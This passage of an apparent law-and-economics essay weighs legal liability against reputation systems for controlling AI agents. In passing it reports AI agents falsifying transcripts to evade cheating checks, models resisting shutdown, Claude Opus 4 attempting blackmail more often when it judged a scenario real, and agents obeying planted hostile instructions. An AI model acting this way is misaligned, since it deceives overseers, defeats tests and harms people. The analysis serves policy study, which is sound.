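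In the Hugging Face attack, which was not a simulation, OpenAI's AI agents researched how to falsify their transcripts so that they would not fail for cheating. They were trying to lower the chance of being caught (p) instead of giving up the gain from cheating (G). If AI agents respond to legal penalties in the same way, the penalties could make misconduct harder to find without making it rarer.

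Losing money may matter less to an AI agent than losing the chance to finish its task. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office and warned the model that it would go bankrupt if it ran out of money. Claude still sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. Later versions did better, so the losses may have been mostly due to a lack of skill.

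A penalty on one copy of an AI agent could deter another copy only if the two had the same goals, and it is unclear which copies do. In Palisade's tests, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the models may simply have reacted to a more dramatic prompt.

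Many AI agents also finish a task and stop within minutes, long before any lawsuit. A fine can't deter an AI agent that will achieve its goal before a court can impose the fine, unless the A-corp's future matters to that goal.

The A-corp removes the need to tell copies of an AI agent apart, because the penalty falls on the company's money. But if its AI agents have no lasting interest in that money, only the human owner loses. The owner may then switch to a more careful model, which is useful, but ordinary liability already encourages that.

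### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents in a way that does not require them to fear a penalty. The agents would have these duties without being legal persons or having rights. For example, an agent might have a duty not to break into computers. Developers would have to design it to meet that duty, so it would refuse an order to break in, even from its principal.

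They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. If the principal has to pay for the henchman's wrongs, the henchman has reason to avoid those that victims can easily detect and trace.

This also answers part of the argument, which Cheong and colleagues share, that liability can't deter software. A loyal AI agent can take its principal's possible losses into account even if it has nothing to lose itself. But it would use the leaked password whenever the chance of being caught was low enough, and it might delete the logs to lower that chance.

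O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about governments using AI henchmen. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but these agents would be much more willing to carry them out. Victims might have no remedy, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

Duties on AI agents would also help claimants who want to hold principals liable for their AI agents' torts, as employers are for their employees' torts. A court would have to find that the AI agent itself committed a tort, which is difficult if the agent has no duties.

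### How developers could train and test for obedience

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating particular laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary because AI models can already read and reason about statutes in ordinary language with some reliability. Future AI agents could look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Leading developers already instruct their agents to follow the law. Developers could also train agents to do so, for example by simulating errands in which a shopping agent finds a leaked password and rewarding the agent for leaving it alone.

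Such training may not work reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that developers can't simply build lawfulness into trained systems, because such systems are not deterministic code. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that recognised it should consult its owner before doing what a stranger asked, but then complied without doing so. They also report that AI agents followed hostile instructions planted in a rules document that outsiders could edit, and went on to attack other AI agents. An AI agent that looks up the law online might likewise follow a forged statute.

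Somebody therefore has to test whether the training worked. O'Keefe and colleagues would require such a test before anyone uses an AI agent in a high-stakes setting. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) says that before a government gives AI agents any of its power, it must verify that they will obey the law even when told to break it.

Suppose a tester plants a leaked password in each of 1,000 simulated errands and the AI agent never uses one. The tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent misuses fewer than 0.3 per cent of the passwords it finds. But if the agent finds 10,000 passwords a year in real use, that rate would still allow up to 30 intrusions a year.

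The calculation also depends on the AI agent behaving the same way outside the test. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail simulation, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. An AI agent that recognises tests could pass them and still break the law once deployed, so a regulator would also need records of what it does in use.

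O'Keefe and colleagues propose fines and lawsuits against people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI henchmen. They also consider denying legal effect to what these AI agents do, and using technical measures to keep them off large computing systems. People would be liable when an AI agent breached its duty, so in practice the duty would give courts a standard for judging the agent's design. This is a smaller change than the A-corp, and courts could apply it without knowing whether software responds to punishment.

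### When the law is unclear or laws conflict

The café owner's AI agent might be fairly sure, but not certain, that the law lets it copy a roaster's public prices. If it refused whenever it had any doubt, it would be of little use to her. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an AI agent take some legal risk, but they don't settle how much, or how the agent should judge an uncertain duty. A sensible rule would allow less risk where the possible harm is greater. A 10 per cent chance of breaking a website's terms might be acceptable, but not the same chance of committing a serious crime.

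They also do not settle which laws AI agents should follow, though they consider core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law more important than specialised rules. In a discussion of O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), a critic objected that an AI agent built to follow human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The objection is unconvincing for an agent that serves one person. The café owner, for example, may care more about cheap beans than about the roaster's rights.

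Sometimes an AI agent can't obey every law that applies to it. Suppose an agent manages a company's records, and EU data protection law seems to require it to delete a customer's messages while a US court has ordered the company to keep them. The agent could leave the messages alone and ask a lawyer, but waiting might break the EU rule. A human records manager would have the same problem, but many copies of one AI agent could make the same wrong choice in thousands of companies before any court corrected it.

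O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a democracy, laws are a more legitimate guide for AI agents than values chosen another way. The argument is much weaker where a government uses its laws to silence critics. Limiting agents' duty to obey the law to a list of basic laws would reduce this danger, but someone would have to decide which laws to include. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

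### Would a separate company shield its owners?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Critics feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year. The Commission never proposed the new status.

The A-corp raises the same concern because its owners would have limited liability, like the shareholders of an ordinary company. If the café owner's A-corp holds $10,000 and the roaster wins $80,000, the roaster may never collect the other $70,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that the owner would still lose her stake, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, which make their AI agents easier to trace. Limited liability also wouldn't protect her if she had ordered the wrongdoing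 herself. Courts can make owners pay when a company hides a fraud, mixes its money with theirs or has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so more readily for A-corps.

At present, courts often won't hold a company's owner personally liable just because the company has too little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on those facts and said that only the legislature could raise the minimum. Someone with many AI agents could divide them among A-corps in the same way. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, but those costs would have to be substantial to do so.

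The pedestrian could also sue the taxi's driver, because an employee who commits a tort is personally liable even if the employer is a limited company. When an AI agent causes the harm, there may be no such employee, so limited liability hurts the victim more than it does in an ordinary company.

Legislators could respond by requiring each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital. Most US states set no minimum for ordinary companies. Germany requires €25,000 for its standard private company, but the company can spend the money on its business, so little may be left when a victim sues. Banks, by contrast, must maintain capital in proportion to the risks they take. A similar rule could require more from an A-corp whose AI agents can enter other companies' systems than from one whose agents only compare prices. This would provide money for victims and give the AI agents more to lose, if they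 do respond to losses. But higher capital requirements would make A-corps less appealing to the owners that limited liability was meant to attract. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has proposed banning companies run by algorithms, because he thinks they would be useful mainly for crime and could register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could still control these companies' access to markets and computing power. They also consider that an AI agent might behave well only until it had enough money to act against people. They argue that a court could confiscate an A-corp's assets, whereas a hostile AI agent without an A-corp would gather resources in secret. But the court would have to act before the agent moved the money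 out of reach.

For now, the case for holding only people responsible is stronger. Limited liability would reduce what victims can recover from an owner, and current AI agents may not respond to the penalty meant to make up for this. The A-corp looks more useful when the owner is in a country whose courts won't cooperate, since victims could collect from any money the A-corp kept locally. But a bond would also provide that money, without limiting what the owner owes.

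## Can reputation systems control AI agents as well as law can?

A dissatisfied customer can leave a bad rating without hiring a lawyer or finding a court with power over the deployer. If later customers read the rating and go elsewhere, the deployer loses money, whatever country it is in. The Maghribi traders relied on a similar threat when they refused to work with known cheats. But unlike a trader, an AI agent may be replaced by different software from one week to the next, so its old ratings may no longer apply.

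### What should a rating attach to?

Suppose the café owner's shopping service has 2,000 good ratings, and the deployer then switches it to a cheaper model. The service keeps its name and ratings, but the ratings describe software it no longer uses.

Customers use ratings to predict how an AI agent will behave. A rating used this way should apply to one model version with one set of instructions and tools, because changing any of these can change what the agent does. Ratings can also give the deployer a reason to prevent misconduct, but only if they apply to the deployer itself, which earns the income and decides how much to spend on testing. The deployer keeps its rating when it updates the agent, so it still has something to lose if it switches to a cheaper model that overspends.

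A rating of the running copy that ordered the grinder is of little use for either purpose. A rating of the developer is often too broad, because one deployer's careless instructions may have caused a bad order.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an AI agent's identity combine its operator, its software version, the tasks and payments it may carry out, and evidence of its past behaviour. The café owner could then see that all 2,000 ratings are older than the current version, provided the deployer had announced the update.

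A user can rate only what she notices. If her AI agent overpays because its deployer has a deal with the seller, she may well give it five stars. If she finds out and complains, the deployer can close the service and offer the same software under a new name.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when people can change their names at no cost. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name.

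If names are permanent, players can punish a cheat by cheating him in the next round, and this threat is enough to keep everyone honest. But a cheat who can change his name at will escapes punishment, because the others can't tell him from an honest newcomer. The remedy is to make newcomers cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them in return, so that starting again under a new name is unpleasant.

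If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the paper's formulas imply that established players in a large population must cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings to make changing names unprofitable. Average earnings then fall from 1 to about 0.95 per round. The loss is small overall, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Players could instead trust all newcomers and agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. This would also deter cheating, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues.

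An honest company with a new AI agent would therefore have to accept low prices or small jobs until customers trusted it. Established companies would face less competition, even if their AI agents were no better.

A fee for each new name is an alternative to dues. The agent in the condition for honesty can gain 100 by cheating, earns a rent of 10 per period and has a discount factor of 0.9. If customers trust every new name and no court can reach him, the fee must be at least 111, because he pays it next period, and 111 paid then is worth 100 today. But an honest newcomer expects to earn only 100 over his whole career, so he would not pay 111 to enter. If the gain from cheating were 50, a fee of 56 would be enough and honest newcomers would still join. Friedman and Resnick add that people differ in wealth, so a fee may exclude the poor and still not deter the rich.

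Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one per marketplace. Nobody has to use it, but other people can distrust anyone who doesn't. The intermediary doesn't need to learn which identifier belongs to whom. In their analogy, the applicant takes a letter containing her new identifier and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.

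For AI agents, this identifier would have to belong to a person or company, because anyone can copy software. One person can also set up many companies, so the intermediary would have to find out who owns each one. A public register could do this more easily than a private rating site.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment with vintage postcards. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer with a score (satisfied customers minus dissatisfied ones) above 2,000. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under one of seven new names. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, and he gave all buyers the same service.

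Buyers were willing to pay the established name about 8.1 per cent more. It sold 63 per cent of its lots, against 56 per cent for the new names. Some of this advantage may have come from Swanson's previous customers, who bid more often on lots under the name they knew. The experiment could not separate the effect of their private experience from that of the public score.

On a $15 lot of postcards, a good reputation earns the seller a premium of about $1.20. Suppose he could keep a buyer's $15 by sending nothing, but would then lose the premium on every later sale. With a discount factor of 0.9 from one sale to the next, the lost premiums are worth $10.80 today, so he cheats. If he sells so often that the discount factor is 0.99, they are worth about $119, so he sends the postcards. Reputation should therefore constrain a busy shopping service better than a deployer that makes a few sales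 and disappears.

But the calculation assumes that customers react to complaints. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues planted one or two complaints against three of the new names and compared them with three new names that had none. Over 35 pairs of lots, the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and the researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which had barely changed.

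Those buyers ignored useful information. In earlier eBay data, among sellers with 5 to 20 good ratings, about 0.7 per cent of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5 per cent for those with one earlier blemish. An AI agent could read every comment before buying, which might make complaints more effective. However, a dishonest seller could plant misleading instructions in the comments.

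### Inflated ratings

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings rose over time in all five online marketplaces it studied. Better service could explain some of this, but *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier analysis of one marketplace, attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise there to customers who had lowered their standards. Customers gave candid feedback when it was private, but scores began to rise when the marketplace made feedback public. A bad public rating hurts the seller, who may complain or retaliate, so customers find it easier to be generous.

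Biased ratings can still help buyers judge sellers. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) combined eBay data with a survey and estimated that buyers could identify a seller's type with over 95 per cent accuracy after 25 transactions. A popular AI agent might complete 25 orders in a few minutes, so customers could learn about an updated version quickly. But if the new version misuses a password once in every 10,000 orders, there is only a 0.25 per cent chance that any of the first 25 customers will see it happen.

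### ERC-8004 in practice

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard to let AI agents from different organisations decide whether to trust each other. It is designed for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public records that no single company controls. An identity registry gives each agent a number linked to a file describing its services. A reputation registry holds scores from customers. A validation registry is for independent checks, such as having someone else rerun a job and compare the results.

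In the first draft, an AI agent had to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted a task. The version that launched in January 2026 lets anyone rate an AI agent except its own owner and operators.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
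| Registered AI agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated AI agents with no ratings left once these reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

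The validation registry was not yet operating on any of the three. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who also found many registrations but little real activity.

An owner can get around the ban on rating his own AI agent by opening another account. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated AI agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Capping scores at 100 would not solve the problem, because the typical AI agent would still need only one extra perfect score to reach an average of 90.

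The scores are also hard to compare because some reviewers use a scale from 0 to 5, others use a scale from 0 to 100, and some enter an AI agent's revenue in dollars.

Xiong and colleagues counted reviewers as coordinated when their accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, because one company may fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of AI agents and gave them the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Even if the method wrongly flagged some honest reviewers, hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the AI agent.

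The standard's designers warned against relying on raw averages and expected other services to filter out unreliable reviewers. The results show that the raw scores are nearly worthless, but they don't show that a good filter is impossible. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each owner's influence, and linking every rating to a payment or completed task. Proof of payment would help less than it seems, because an owner could pay his own AI agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. They also suggest requiring a deposit that a reviewer forfeits if someone successfully disputes the review. That would cost the owner more, but someone would have to judge the dispute.

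A fraudster might not need fake ratings. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out that an ERC-8004 identity is a token its owner can transfer. Someone could therefore buy an AI agent's identity, along with its good record, and use it for different software.

### Do AI agents protect their own reputations?

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip would make selfish AI agents help each other. They built the agents on eight language models and instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term gain. In the main game, a donor could give up points so that a recipient gained more. No pair met twice, so the recipient could never repay the donor directly. In the version with gossip, the recipient told the whole group what the donor had done and could praise or criticise it.

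Without gossip, the AI agents built on six of the eight models never gave anything. With gossip, donors gave in 60 to 100 per cent of rounds on average, depending on the model. But agents built on models designed for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to give, even with gossip, if they knew when the game would end. They also tended to give less when future points were worth less. A self-interested trader who valued his reputation only for the business it brought him would behave the same way.

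The AI agents coped fairly well with bad behaviour. They gave less and less to a player that always refused to give. With most of the models, the honest AI agents still earned more than two players who conspired to praise each other and slander everyone else.

However, the AI agents sought points because they were instructed to, and agents that cheated could not return under a new name. A real AI agent that finishes its job in minutes may have as little reason to protect its reputation as a player who knows the game is about to end. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might behave differently.

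### Did the 2026 incidents cost developers customers?

It isn't clear whether OpenAI or any other developer lost customers because of the incidents in 2026. Revenue alone wouldn't show this, because a developer may lose cautious customers but still grow if demand for AI is rising. A better test would compare how many existing customers left before and after an incident became public, both at that developer and at its rivals. It would also help to know why they left.

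Even customers who disapproved may have seen no better alternative. If they believed OpenAI's claim that its rivals have the same problem, they had little reason to switch. Customers may also be satisfied with a product that harms other people. The café owner got her beans, but her AI agent corrupted the coffee roaster's database. The roaster was never the deployer's customer, so it cannot respond by taking its business elsewhere.

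### Law and reputation side by side

| | Law | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Proof of who caused the harm and a legal ground for liability | A report that customers believe, and that reaches them before they deal with the AI agent |
| Reach across borders | Weak unless the defendant has local assets or customers, or a foreign court helps | Wherever customers read ratings, but weak if the deployer can change its name |
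| Speed | Often years, though courts can issue urgent orders | Minutes or days once someone notices the harm |
| Cost | High even for a small claim | Low for each rating, but honest newcomers lose business |
| Wrongful punishment | Courts make mistakes, but the defendant can answer the claim and appeal | False ratings are cheap, and there may be no appeal |
| Large one-time gains | Can deter if the sanction is large enough and the defendant can pay it | Fails if the gain exceeds the value of future business |
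| Harm to strangers | Strangers can sue if the law gives them a claim | Strangers have no business to withdraw, and customers may not care |

The condition for honesty shows how much reputation and law can make up for each other's weaknesses. In the original example, if exclusion is certain, the agent loses 90 of the 100 he gains by cheating, so a legal sanction of 200 has to succeed in only 5 per cent of cases to cancel the remaining 10.

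Suppose that fake ratings or new names let half of all cheats keep their business, so q falls from 1 to 0.5. The expected loss of business is then 45, and the law has to supply the other 55. The probability of a successful claim must rise to 55/200 = 0.275, so victims would have to win and collect five and a half times as often as before.

A cheat may also lose business only temporarily. If he can return under a new name and regain full trust after three periods of dues, he loses about 24 instead of 90, so the probability of a successful claim must be about 0.38.

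If the gain from cheating is 1,000, improving the ratings hardly matters. An agent that is certain to be excluded still loses only 90, and a sanction of 200 is too small even if every victim wins. The sanction would have to be at least 910, and the agent would have to be able to pay it.

### Where one can replace the other

Ratings can largely control AI agents when the harm they cause is small, frequent and visible to customers. If a shopping service often delivers late or buys grinders with the wrong voltage, few customers will sue, especially in another country. But they can leave, and their ratings can persuade others not to join. A regulator would add little beyond making sure the ratings were honest.

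Legal guarantees can replace a long record of good conduct. If a new deployer posts a $50,000 bond, customers with small orders have a reason to trust it on its first day. An honest newcomer then has less need to accept low pay while it builds a reputation. The bond depends on a court or other trusted body to decide when customers may claim the money, which is why Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees easier to use on the internet.

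Law has to provide most of the control when the victims are strangers, when customers can't detect the misconduct, or when one act of misconduct can bring in more than years of honest business. A regulator can inspect a deployer's contracts with sellers and find a secret commission that thousands of satisfied customers missed. The roaster can sue even if the café owner is happy with the service.

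### Where each needs the other

The operator of a rating system needs to know when two names belong to the same owner, which company registers and identity checks can show. The system also needs protection from fake reviews. A US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from buying or selling them since October 2024, but the agency still has to find out who wrote them. Reviewers who open new accounts on a public blockchain for a fraction of a cent will be hard to trace.

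A court judgment can give customers better information than an anonymous score, because the deployer could first defend itself at a hearing. Online marketplaces could display unpaid judgments beside a deployer's ratings, much as the private judge in the model of the Champagne fairs reported unpaid judgments to merchants who asked.

Such a display would also help get court judgments paid. The English deployer might ignore a Spanish judgment for $80,000 that no English court would enforce. But if marketplaces showed the judgment and the deployer expected to lose future business worth $500,000 as a result, it would do better to pay. The display would not influence a deployer that was about to close, and marketplaces would have to remove judgments promptly once the deployer had paid or won an appeal.

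Concern for reputation can also make the law harder to enforce. A developer that expects to lose customers when an incident becomes public has a reason to conceal it besides the fear of being sued. It may also pay a victim to settle confidentially, which compensates the victim but keeps later customers from learning of the incident. A legal duty to report serious incidents, which a private settlement could not override, would give customers and regulators the information they need.
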